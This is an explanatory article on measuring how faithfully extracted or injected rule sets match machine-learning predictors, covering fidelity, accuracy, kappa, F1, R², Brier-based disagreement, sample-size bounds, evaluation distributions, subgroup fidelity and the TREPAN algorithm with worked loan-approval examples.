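# Fidelity of rules extracted from, or injected into, machine-learning models

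## Rule sets, predictors and the meaning of fidelity

Rule extraction starts with a trained machine-learning model and produces explicit rules that describe how it behaves. Rule injection starts with explicit rules and produces a model whose outputs depend on them or conform to them. In both cases, the rules and the model can give different outputs for the same input. Fidelity usually means how closely the rules' outputs match the model's.

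The field goes back to the end of the 1980s. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces it to Gallant, who built expert systems with a neural network as the knowledge base and wrote a routine that extracted if-then rules from a simple network, so that the system could explain its inferences. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, found that work on extraction grew in the 1990s, then declined, and has picked up again in recent years. Injection methods are mostly newer. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 132 extraction methods and 117 injection methods, and dates most of the injection methods to after 2010. Some of the demand for these methods is legal. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale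 and colleagues, 2018) cites the European Union's data-protection regulation, which to some extent gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, though legal scholars disagree about how far that right goes.

### One loan decision, two ways of making it

A predictor is the trained model itself: a function, fitted to examples, that takes an input and returns an output. Take a bank that approves or refuses loans on the basis of three numbers, namely the applicant's yearly income and existing debt (both in thousands of euros) and the years the applicant has spent in the current job. The smallest neural network that could do this is a single neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that training on past loans has produced these weights:

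score = 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.20 × years − 2

The bank approves the loan if the score is above zero. The training procedure adjusted the weights until the answers fitted the record of past loans.

A rule set is any symbolic description that people can read and a program can execute. For the same loan it might be:

1. If income is at least 40 and debt is below 10, approve.
2. Otherwise, refuse.

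A decision tree could express the same content by testing income first and debt second. Each path from root to leaf is an if-then rule, so converting a tree to rules is mechanical, and Ciatto and colleagues regard the differences between rule lists, trees and tables as mostly syntactic. Logic formulas also count as rule sets, as do automata, which step through a finite number of states as they process a sequence.

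Here are four applicants, with the answer each gets from the neuron and from the rules.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Years in job | Score | Predictor | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | approve | approve |
| B | 90 | 15 | 3 | 1.60 | approve | refuse |
| C | 42 | 9 | 1 | −0.60 | refuse | approve |
| D | 25 | 12 | 4 | −1.15 | refuse | refuse |

The rules and the neuron give the same result for A and D but different results for B and C, so the rules' fidelity over these four people is 50%. Applicant B has more debt than rule 1 allows, but a high income offsets this in the neuron's sum. Applicant C narrowly meets both thresholds in rule 1, but three weak numbers add up to a score below zero.

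An oblique rule, whose condition is an inequality over a weighted combination of inputs, would remove both disagreements. The rule "If 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.20 × years is more than 2, approve" matches this neuron on every possible applicant. Such a short rule can match exactly only because the predictor is a single neuron, which is hardly opaque. A network with several layers passes the outputs of many such units to further units, and in general no short inequality reproduces the result. Most of the extraction methods that Ciatto and colleagues reviewed produce simpler rules, with conditions on one input at a time, like rule 1. The form of the rules therefore limits their fidelity before extraction begins.

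The 50% figure also depends on who the applicants are. Among people with incomes above 60 and debts below 10, the neuron and the rules both approve everyone, so fidelity is 100%. A fidelity score means very little without its evaluation distribution, which is the distribution of inputs over which agreement was measured.

### Extraction and injection

Ciatto and colleagues define extraction as any algorithm that accepts a trained predictor and returns symbolic knowledge which "reflects the behaviour of the predictor with high fidelity". By "symbolic" they mean any language that both people and computers can interpret, which excludes the arrays of numbers that make up a neural network. Because fidelity is part of the definition, an algorithm that returns readable rules with little resemblance to the predictor does not count as extraction.

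The extracted rules must therefore be executable, so that they can make predictions themselves. If the original model classifies images, the rules must classify the same kind of images so that the two can be compared. The definition is a little looser than ideal here, because it also allows plain human-readable text as an output. A person can read a paragraph about how a bank's model treats debt and find it convincing, but nobody can run a thousand applicants through it and count the mismatches with the model.

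The same review defines injection as any algorithm that affects how a predictor draws its inferences, so that its predictions are "computed as a function of, or made consistent with" some given symbolic knowledge. Some methods convert the rules into numbers and give them to the predictor as an additional input. Its predictions are then a function of the rules but may still contradict them. Only "made consistent with" requires agreement, for which the review posits a consistency score as the counterpart of fidelity.

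Ciatto and colleagues again use the example of a loan, with a rule that people from a certain minority should get one whenever their annual income exceeds a threshold. A predictor injected with this rule should respect it in its outputs, or at least violate it as little as possible. The review's general description of the score is vaguer. It says the score measures how well the predictor "can take advantage of the injected knowledge", which, read literally, could mean a gain in accuracy. Only the narrower reading, counting violations, concerns agreement between the rules and the predictor.

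The two scores measure different errors. A disagreement between a predictor and the rules extracted from it is an error in the rules, because they were meant to describe the predictor, whereas a disagreement with an injected rule is an error in the predictor, which was meant to follow the rule. The rules also tend to differ in coverage. An extracted rule set normally gives an answer for every applicant, but the minority-lending rule doesn't determine the outcome for anyone outside the group or below the threshold. Even if a predictor always obeyed that rule, the rule would be a poor description of what the predictor does with most applicants.

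Extraction and injection can be combined. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, treat extraction as the inverse of injection (which they call encoding) and describe a cycle in which background knowledge goes into a network, training adds to it, and extraction recovers what the network has learned. Ciatto and colleagues propose a similar loop for debugging predictors, in which a data scientist corrects extracted rules that look wrong and injects the corrected set into the predictor. The loop requires the rules and the predictor to agree closely after both extraction and injection. If the extracted rules have low fidelity, the data scientist may correct a rule that the predictor never followed. If the injection fails, the correction changes the rules but has little effect on the predictor's behaviour.

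### The four criteria of 1995, and a word with several meanings

Most later work on extraction takes its criteria from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. They classified extraction methods along five dimensions. One was the quality of the rules, which included accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Nine years later, Zhou still called this the prevailing framework and gave the usual definitions. Accuracy is the percentage of test cases that the rules classify correctly, and fidelity is the percentage on which the rules and the network give the same classification. Comprehensibility is measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. This is easy to count, but it is a crude measure of whether a person understands the rules.

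Consistency, in the 1995 sense, means that rules extracted under different training sessions classify the test cases in the same way. If the bank retrains its network on the same past loans from different random weights, the new network may differ slightly, and the extracted rule list may have a debt limit of 12 where the first had 10. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 11 would then be refused under the first list and approved under the second. The more such applicants there are, the lower the consistency. Each list may still match its own network perfectly, so low consistency can simply reflect instability in the training procedure.

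The consistency score that Ciatto and colleagues attach to injection has little to do with this, since it relates one predictor to one set of injected rules and needs only a single training session. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) uses the word in a third sense, in which a rule set is consistent if some network could obey all of its rules at once. Rules can fail this condition before any network has been trained. "Compliance" is a safer name for the injection score, which measures how closely a predictor's outputs conform to the rules injected into it, because nothing else in this literature goes by that name.

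The meaning of "fidelity" has varied slightly less. The same 2025 paper uses new names for its properties because terms such as "fidelity" and "completeness" often refer in the literature to agreement with the training data rather than with the network. Agreement with the training data is much closer to accuracy, and confusing the two kinds of agreement can lead to badly wrong conclusions about a rule set.

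### Fidelity and accuracy

Accuracy measures how often a rule set's answers match the true labels, such as whether a borrower repaid. Fidelity is calculated the same way, but with the predictor's answers, right or wrong, in place of the true labels. Guidotti and colleagues treat the black box as an oracle, computing the ordinary accuracy measures with its outputs taken as the truth.

Suppose a bank tests a predictor with two possible answers on 1,000 past loans, and the predictor is right on 900. An analyst extracts a rule set that disagrees with the predictor on 60 of these loans, so its fidelity is 94%. How accurate are the rules?

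The predictor's accuracy of 90% and the rules' fidelity of 94% do not determine how accurately the rules decide loans. Because there are only two possible answers, whenever the rules and the predictor disagree, exactly one of them is right. If all 60 disagreements fall among the 900 cases that the predictor got right, the rules are wrong on those 60 and right on 840 cases in total, for an accuracy of 84%. If all 60 fall among the predictor's 100 errors, the rules correct those errors and are right on 960 cases, or 96%. If the disagreements split evenly between the two groups, 30 and 30, the rules are 90% accurate, the same as the predictor.

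(With three or more possible answers the limits stay where they are, but the arithmetic in between is looser, since the rules can depart from one wrong answer and land on another.)

Accuracy does not determine fidelity either. Suppose the predictor and the rules are each right on 900 of the 1,000 cases. Fidelity is 100% if they make exactly the same 100 mistakes, but 80% if they make mistakes on entirely different cases, because they then disagree on 200. So if a rule set "loses no accuracy" compared with the network, that is fairly weak evidence that it describes the network.

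Fidelity determines the rules' accuracy only at the extreme. Rules with 100% fidelity on a test set make every mistake the predictor makes there, and have exactly its accuracy. Zhou notes that many researchers have seen extracted rules generalise better than the network they came from, as the rules do in the 96% scenario. The analyst would have to put 60 mistakes back into those rules to reach 100% fidelity. Whether that is desirable depends on what the rules are for.

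### Where the rules come from and how far they reach

Pedagogical extraction methods run the predictor on many inputs and fit rules to its outputs. For example, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presents TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree from a network's outputs. Decompositional methods build rules from the predictor's internal parts, such as its weights or individual neurons. Nearly half of the extraction methods in the review by Ciatto and colleagues are pedagogical. Pedagogical methods can in principle work on any predictor, whereas each decompositional method needs a particular kind. Fidelity is defined the same way for both, since it compares only the outputs of the rules and the predictor.

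A global description covers the predictor's behaviour over all the inputs it is meant to handle. A local description covers a single decision, or a small neighbourhood of inputs around it. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, tried both on neural networks that had learned people's preferences among recipes, and they require an explanation to have high fidelity only "on a suitable region of the input space". The choice of region matters a great deal. For example, "If income is above 60 and debt is below 10, approve" is a local rule that always matches the bank's neuron within its region, but it does not apply to applicant B, who has an income of 90 and a debt of 15.

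## Measuring agreement between rules and a predictor

Fidelity is a probability, so it needs a distribution. Write M for the predictor, R for the rule set and μ for the evaluation distribution. Draw an input X at random from μ and run it through both:

fidelity = 1 − P(R(X) ≠ M(X)), with X drawn from μ

The probability covers every input that μ could produce, which is usually too many to run. People estimate it by drawing n inputs from μ, counting those on which the two outputs match, and dividing by n. *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2021) and *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) define fidelity as this fraction. This definition is convenient, but it makes an estimate look like an exact property of the rules.

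The bank's rules matched its predictor on 940 of 1,000 past loans, so the measured fidelity F is 94%. If the cases are independent, the standard error of F is the square root of F(1 − F)/n, where n is the number of cases. Here that is about 0.75 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 92.5% to 95.5%. The bank would need four times as many loans to halve the interval's width.

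More cases are fairly easy to get, because fidelity doesn't involve the true labels. The bank needs only application forms to measure it. For accuracy, the bank has to wait until borrowers repay or default, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### Correcting for chance

If the predictor approves 95% of applicants, the rule "approve everyone" has 95% fidelity, although it contains no information about which applicants the predictor refuses.

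Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists first used to compare two human judges, corrects for this. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, give the formula:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, which is the fidelity, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if the rules kept their overall approval rate but assigned approvals at random. The chance that the rules and the predictor both approve is the product of their approval rates, and the chance that both refuse is the product of their refusal rates. Adding the two gives p_e. For "approve everyone", p_e is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Observed agreement is also 0.95, so kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of one.

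We can compare that rule with two others on 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom the predictor refuses. The "half-right" rule also refuses 50 applicants, but the predictor refuses only 25 of them. The "strict" rule refuses 100 applicants, including all 50 that the predictor refuses.

| Rule set | Refused by both | Refused by predictor only | Refused by rules only | Fidelity | Chance agreement | Kappa | F1 on refusals |
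|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95% | 95.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Half-right | 25 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 90.5% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Strict | 50 | 0 | 50 | 95% | 86.0% | 0.64 | 0.67 |

All three disagree with the predictor on exactly 50 people, and fidelity alone can't separate them.

The last column shows F1, another common remedy. Ramon and colleagues suggest an "f-score fidelity" for cases where the predictor gives one answer much more often than the other, and *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) uses F1 to evaluate extracted decision trees. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the rules' refusals that the predictor also refuses) and recall (the share of the predictor's refusals that the rules also refuse). The score depends on which answer the analyst treats as the one of interest. If that answer is approval, "approve everyone" gets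 an F1 of 0.97, so an F1 fidelity means little unless the report names the answer used.

Correcting for chance can make agreement look much weaker on real data. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares how AI systems from different providers fail at commercial recommendations. Raw agreement between providers was 95.1%, but kappa was only 0.29 because one category was so common that chance alone would have produced 93.0% agreement.

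Kappa also has problems. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes a well-known paradox in which kappa can be low although the two sides nearly always agree, because one outcome dominates. This is arguably what a correction for chance should do. The second problem, which Delgado and Tibau call the bias paradox, is harder to defend. For the same observed agreement, kappa tends to be higher when the two sides have different answer rates. This raises kappa for the strict rules in the table, because refusing twice as many people as the predictor lowers the agreement expected by chance. Delgado and Tibau also found cases in which a worse classifier gets a higher kappa than a better one against the same labels. They prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which for two possible answers is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of answers coded as 0 and 1. The choice hardly matters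 for the table's examples, where the coefficient is 0.47 for the half-right rules and 0.69 for the strict ones. Their objection is about classifiers scored against true labels, but it also applies to rule sets scored against a predictor, because the arithmetic is identical. It is safest to publish the four counts, from which a reader can compute any of these measures.

Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024), in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, used kappa to measure agreement between rules and predictors on 30 tabular datasets. They trained random forests, support vector machines and boosted trees, set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing, and used several methods to fit rules to each predictor's decisions. Mean kappa ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 on the data used for fitting, but only from 0.82 to 0.84 on the test data. The methods that reached 0.99 or 1.00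 in fitting did no better than the others on the test data. Fidelity measured on the cases used to fit the rules is therefore very weak evidence of fidelity on other cases.

Kozielski and colleagues also fitted rules to the true labels, without using the predictor's decisions. For the random forests and boosted trees, these rules agreed with the predictor on test data about as well as rules fitted to its decisions, with mean kappas of 0.81 to 0.84. For the support vector machines, they agreed less well, at 0.72 to 0.77. So two models can reach a kappa in the low 0.80s simply because they have learned the same task, and kappa doesn't correct for that kind of agreement.

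### Numbers and probabilities

Many predictors return a number, such as a price or a credit score, and exact matches are then too much to ask. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* uses mean squared error for these. The trouble with squared error is that it depends on the units, so an error of 0.5 may be tiny or enormous. R-squared removes the units by comparing the error with the variation in the predictor's own outputs. *φ-Table* (2025), which summarises a predictor as a table of linear coefficients, uses it as the measure of surrogate fidelity:

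R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between predictor and surrogate) / (sum of squared differences between predictor and its own mean)

A value of 1 means exact agreement, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than always returning the predictor's average output.

A high R² on a model's scores doesn't guarantee high fidelity on the decisions that follow from them. The four loan applicants from the first section had scores of 0.40, 1.60, −0.60 and −1.15. Suppose an analyst describes these scores with the following rules: if income is at least 60, the score is 1.5; otherwise, if debt is below 10, it is 0; otherwise it is −1. The rules return 0, 1.5, 0 and −1. The squared differences add up to 0.55, against a total variation of 4.39, so R² is 0.87. But the rules give applicants A and C the same score, while the bank approves A and refuses C, so no cut-off could make the rules match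 both decisions.

Some methods need a fidelity score for a single input. *BELLATREX* (Dedja, Nakano and colleagues, 2022) selects a few rules from a random forest for each case and tunes the selection on that case. Its fidelity score is one minus the distance between the forest's output and the rules' output. If the forest gives a probability of 0.80 and the rules give 0.74, fidelity is 0.94. The distance also works for vectors, such as the probabilities of several diseases, but for outputs in euros or years it again depends on the units.

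Probabilities deserve a measure of their own. A predictor that gives one applicant a 51% chance of repaying and another a 99% chance may approve both, and a count of matching decisions treats the two cases alike. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, instead averages the squared difference between the two probabilities:

D = average of (g(X) − f(X))², with X drawn from μ

Here f(X) is the predictor's probability and g(X) is the surrogate's. D measures disagreement, so lower is better.

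Squaring may look arbitrary, but it has a justification in the theory of forecasting. The Brier loss of a forecast p is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that the predictor's probability f is the true chance of the event. A surrogate that forecasts g then has an expected loss of

f(1 − g)² + (1 − f)g² = g² − 2fg + f

The predictor forecasts f, so replacing g with f gives its expected loss, f − f². Subtracting this from the surrogate's expected loss leaves g² − 2fg + f², which is (g − f)². The squared difference is therefore the surrogate's expected regret, meaning the extra Brier loss expected from forecasting with the surrogate instead of the predictor. If f is 0.7 and g is 0.6, the expected loss is 0.21 for the predictor and 0.22 for the surrogate, so the regret is 0.01.

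The derivation treats the predictor's probability as the truth, so a small regret is not evidence that the forecasts are good. It also requires the surrogate to output a probability. Some decision trees do, for example by returning the share of approvals in each leaf. A linear formula can return values such as 1.2 or −0.1, in which case the squared difference still measures disagreement but is no longer a Brier regret.

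Is a D of 0.05 good? That depends on how hard the predictor is to imitate. Burger borrows the idea of a skill score from weather forecasting and compares the surrogate with an explicit reference predictor r:

skill = 1 − D(surrogate) / D(reference)

A surrogate that agrees exactly with the predictor has a skill of 1, one that does only as well as the reference has a skill of 0, and one that does worse has a negative skill. If the reference is a constant equal to the predictor's average output on the evaluation sample, skill equals R².

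Kappa fits the same pattern, since it can be written as 1 − (1 − p_o)/(1 − p_e), or one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement of a random reference. But that reference takes its approval rate from the rules under test, so each rule set is compared with a different one, which explains why the strict rules did so well. Against a fixed reference of "approve everyone", both the half-right and the strict rules have a skill of zero, because they and the reference each make 50 mismatches. Whether zero or kappa's 0.64 is the fairer score for the strict rules depends on how much the analyst cares about finding the refusals. Burger's version at least makes the comparison explicit. Given the results of Kozielski and colleagues, a good reference for extracted rules would be a rule set of similar size fitted to the true labels. If the extracted rules agreed with the predictor more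 often than that reference did, they would have captured something about this particular predictor.

Each measure can miss some disagreements, so some researchers combine several. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for simple rules that reproduce the predictions of large networks for tabular data. They accept a rule as a faithful surrogate only if its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the network's, its accuracy is within three percentage points of the network's, and kappa on held-out data is at least 0.8. The rule must also pass a test that intervenes on the network's internal parts. The candidate rule for TabPFNv2 met all the conditions on 40 of 49 datasets, and a different rule for TabICLv2 met them on 43. The best rule for a third network, Mitra, failed because its accuracy was 4.5 points off, although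 its correlation was 0.89. Biloš and colleagues describe the cut-offs as conventional. Shifting the correlation and accuracy limits by 0.05 in either direction changed the result on only a few datasets.

### How many test cases a claim needs

The standard error is misleading when the rules match the predictor on every test case. F is then 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the fidelity seems certain. Surgeons face the same problem when they estimate the risk of a complication that has not yet occurred. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons of a formula that they credit to Hanley. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n, for n above 30.

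If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), which equals 0.05 when np is about 3, so the limit is about 3/n.

| Test cases without a disagreement | Upper 95% limit on disagreement | Fidelity one can claim |
|---|---|---|
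| 100 | 3% | 97% |
| 300 | 1% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 99.99% |

Each additional nine in the claimed agreement, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires ten times as many cases. A single disagreement raises the numerator of the upper bound on the disagreement rate from 3 to about 4.7, so claiming 99.9% agreement then requires about 4,700 cases.

The cases must be independent draws from the evaluation distribution. Three thousand small variations on one applicant's form provide a lot of information about that applicant but little about the bank's customers. The cases also must not have been used to choose the rules. If an analyst tries 50 rule sets on the same 3,000 cases and keeps the one without a mismatch, its perfect score is partly due to luck, and the analyst needs to test it on new cases before making the claim.

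Each group that a claim mentions has its own limit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that the rule of three works for subgroups such as age bands. If only 60 of the bank's 3,000 clean cases are applicants under 25, the upper limit on disagreement for that group is 5%, and the overall figure of 99.9% provides almost no information about them.

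A proof is needed to show that the rules and the predictor agree on 100% of an unlimited range of inputs, or to bound how much they can disagree on any single input, because no finite sample can establish either.

### Why the evaluation distribution belongs in the definition

As with the loan rules, a fidelity score can change when only the inputs do. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, give a clean example. They asked how well an open language model can stand in for a closed one, so their surrogate is a second large model and not a rule set, but the measurement works in the same way. One pair was Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, which they tested on yes-or-no questions. For each question they took each model's log-odds, a number that is positive when the model leans towards "true" and negative when it leans towards "false", and calculated the squared correlation r²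 between the two models. (Unlike R², r² ignores any constant rescaling, so a surrogate whose outputs are always half the predictor's would still score 1.)

Over all the questions, r² was 0.66, but it was only 0.42 among questions whose correct answer was "true" and 0.35 among those whose correct answer was "false". The log-odds form two clusters, one for each answer, and much of the pooled correlation comes from the distance between the clusters. A good part of the 0.66 therefore arises because both models usually answer correctly, and less of it reflects similar degrees of confidence. Chlenski and colleagues also measure fidelity under interventions, by deleting parts of the prompt.

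Burger writes the dependence on the distribution as a formula. Divide the inputs into regions that don't overlap. The total disagreement is then a weighted average:

D(total) = sum over regions of (share of inputs in the region) × (D within the region)

The evaluation distribution determines each region's share of the inputs, and the predictor and surrogate determine the error within each region. A region with few inputs adds little to the total error, however bad the surrogate is there.

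Burger's first experiment tested how much this can hide. It used 2,000 artificial points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class, and a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons as the predictor. Burger picked 50 inputs to explain, all with a predicted probability between 0.49 and 0.51, where the network was almost undecided. For each input, Burger scattered 3,000 random points around it, fitted a logistic surrogate to the network's outputs on those points, and evaluated the surrogate on another 4,500 points scattered the same way.

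| Distance from the explained input | Share of evaluation points | Mean squared disagreement | Skill against a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 and above | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.74 |

Multiplying each region's error by its share and adding the results gives the overall figure of 0.0536, apart from rounding. The error close to the explained input was twice that. The typical gap between the two probabilities was about 33 percentage points near the input and 23 overall. The explanation is therefore least reliable near the input it is meant to explain, even though the skill score of 0.74 looks reassuring.

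The design makes the gap larger than it might otherwise be. All the explained inputs were on the network's decision boundary, where its output changes fastest. The random points had a standard deviation of 1 in a dataset only about three units wide, so the supposedly local surrogate had to fit most of the dataset with one smooth slope. A tighter neighbourhood would probably have reduced the error near the centre. Still, no one could have detected the gap from the overall score alone.

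Burger's second experiment tested whether artificial inputs were physically possible. Local explanation methods often generate such inputs by adding random noise to a real one, and the results may be inputs that the predictor would never receive in practice. Burger took five numerical features from the Adult census dataset: age, years of education, capital gain, capital loss and weekly working hours. For each of 250 people, Burger generated 5,000 variations with independent noise on each feature, 5,000 with noise that preserved the correlations between features, and 5,000 by resampling similar real records. A variation counted as possible if it had no negative age, gain or loss and no more than 168 working hours in a week.

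With independent noise, 72.9% of the artificial people were impossible, compared with 73.2% when the noise preserved the correlations. Resampling real records produced none. The noise produced so many impossible people because most people in the data have a capital gain and a capital loss of exactly zero. Symmetric noise makes each value negative half the time, so the chance that at least one is negative is 75%. The share of impossible people therefore depends heavily on the choice of features. With a different set of six, which left out capital gains and losses, the noise generator from the explanation method LIME produced only 0.2%.

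Preserving correlations does help avoid combinations that are possible but very unusual, which are a milder problem. In a dataset of breast tumours, the mean radius and mean perimeter are almost perfectly correlated. With independent noise, 66.4% of the artificial tumours fell in regions with hardly any real ones, compared with 11.7% when the noise preserved the correlation.

Burger acknowledges that neither problem proves a surrogate is inaccurate. Someone testing a predictor's robustness may want strange inputs. But if three quarters of the evaluation inputs describe people with negative capital gains or losses, the fidelity score mostly measures how well the surrogate matches the predictor on impossible inputs.

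In the third experiment, Burger kept the predictor and the evaluation inputs fixed and changed only the inputs used for fitting. The predictor was a random forest of 100 trees on six Adult features. For 250 people, Burger used LIME's fitting procedure to produce linear surrogates from 1,500 nearby records, either intact or with the values of some or all features shuffled between records. Burger scored every surrogate on the 50 most similar people in the held-out data. Squared disagreement stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, but shuffling all features changed which feature had the largest coefficient in the surrogate for 20.4% of the people.

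Some of that is sampling noise. When Burger drew a second sample of intact records, the top feature changed for 8.0% of the people, so shuffling accounts for perhaps 12 points of the 20. Fidelity stayed the same under shuffling when averaged over the 50 neighbours, but the error at the explained person's own data point fell by about a fifth, from 0.043 to 0.034. With LIME's own generator, disagreement rose to 0.0172 and the top feature differed for 90% of the people. That generator differs from the others in several ways, so the experiment can't identify the cause. About 18% of the resulting surrogates' outputs also fell outside the range from 0 to 1, so the Brier interpretation doesn't apply to them.

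Two surrogates with the same fidelity can therefore identify different features as important, and the fidelity score cannot be used to choose between them.

### Subgroups and the predictor's own mistakes

The regional formula works for any division of the inputs, and dividing them by rule is a natural choice. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) measures fidelity on subsets because each rule describes only some of the cases. A rule that covers 5% of applicants may match the predictor on just 60% of them while the whole rule set scores 97%, if the other rules match on about 99% of theirs. Anyone given that rule as the explanation for a refusal should know that its fidelity is only 60%.

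Separating the cases the predictor gets right from those it gets wrong is also useful. Lal and Mithal report fidelity separately on the test cases that their neural networks misclassified, because people often want explanations to help them debug a model. Their comparisons included a simplified version of the tree-growing algorithm TREPAN.

| Dataset | Fidelity of TREPAN's tree, all test cases | Fidelity on the network's errors |
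|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.949 | 0.855 |
| Contraception | 0.936 | 0.904 |
| Nursery (admissions) | 0.984 | 0.875 |
| Cars (acceptability) | 0.951 | 0.385 |

Fidelity was lower on the network's errors in all four datasets, and much lower on Cars. The network's accuracy on Cars was 96.2%, so its errors made up 3.8% of the test cases and hardly affected the average fidelity. The regional formula implies that the tree matched the network on about 97% of the cases the network got right and less than 40% of those it got wrong.

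The tree was right whenever it disagreed with one of the network's mistakes, which helped keep its accuracy on Cars at 96.0%, almost the same as the network's. The tree would be close to useless for debugging because it leaves out most of the network's mistakes, even though it looks like an excellent description of the network when judged by accuracy or overall fidelity alone.

Lal and Mithal's explanation is that this version of TREPAN learns only from the network's answers on its training data, whereas the errors on new cases come from patterns that the network learned wrongly or had too few examples to learn. That is plausible, but the Cars figure is very rough. The error fidelities they report for this dataset, 0.385, 0.462 and 0.538, correspond to 5, 6 and 7 matches out of 13, so the test set probably contained 13 errors. A 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 13 runs from about 14%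 to 68%. The drop on Adult, from 0.949 to 0.855, is smaller but is based on many more errors, since the network was wrong on nearly 15% of a much larger dataset.

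## Extracting rules by querying a predictor

Pedagogical methods fit rules to a predictor's outputs. They can get as many labelled examples as they need by querying the predictor with new inputs, and they work even on a commercial model that returns only predictions. Fidelity drops mainly when the rules are too simple to match the predictor, or when the queries differ from the inputs the predictor receives in practice.

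### TREPAN, step by step

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1995, is still the clearest example of the approach. Ordinary tree-growing algorithms divide the training examples between branches at each split, so splits near the bottom of the tree depend on very few examples and are often poor. To compensate, TREPAN generates new inputs and uses the network to label them.

The algorithm first replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's predictions. From then on, it learns to reproduce the network's predictions, including the wrong ones.

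TREPAN then grows the tree one node at a time. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each split. These were the training examples that reached the node, with generated queries making up any shortfall. To generate a query, TREPAN draws each input's value separately from that input's distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path from the root. At a node below "debt is under 10", for example, every query has a debt under 10, but its income and years in the job can be any values that occur in the data.

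To choose a split, TREPAN first finds the single-input test that best separates the answers by a standard measure. It then tries to extend this test into an m-of-n condition, which holds when at least m of its n parts hold. For the bank, this might be "at least 2 of: income is at least 40; debt is below 10; at least 3 years in the job". The search adds one part at a time, either keeping m fixed or raising it by one. An ordinary tree would need several splits to express the same condition.

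Most tree-growing algorithms finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN instead expands the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the tree's estimated agreement with the network on those inputs. Suppose 40% of applicants reach one node, where fidelity is 95%, and 5% reach another, where fidelity is 50%. The first scores 0.020 and the second 0.025, so TREPAN expands the second. The score is the node's contribution to the total disagreement, so each expansion goes where there is most to gain.

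TREPAN makes a node a leaf once its queries to the network make it very likely that nearly all inputs reaching the node get the same answer. Specifically, the probability that the most common answer's share is below 1 − ε must be less than δ. Craven and Shavlik set both to 0.05. By an exact calculation, 59 queries are then enough if they all get the same answer, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. This stopping criterion allows up to 5% of the inputs at a leaf to get a different answer from the network.

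The last control limits the tree's size. Craven and Shavlik allowed 15 internal nodes, the number in a complete binary tree of depth four, to keep the trees readable. They tested TREPAN on four datasets and compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that grows trees from the true labels.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 internal nodes | TREPAN internal nodes | Conditions in TREPAN's splits |
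|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 | 36.0 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 | 20.8 |

These are averages over repeated splits of the data, and fidelity was measured on real test cases, not generated queries. TREPAN's trees have fewer nodes than C4.5's, but node counts slightly understate their size because one m-of-n split can contain several conditions. Measured by the number of conditions, TREPAN's trees are much smaller only on protein coding.

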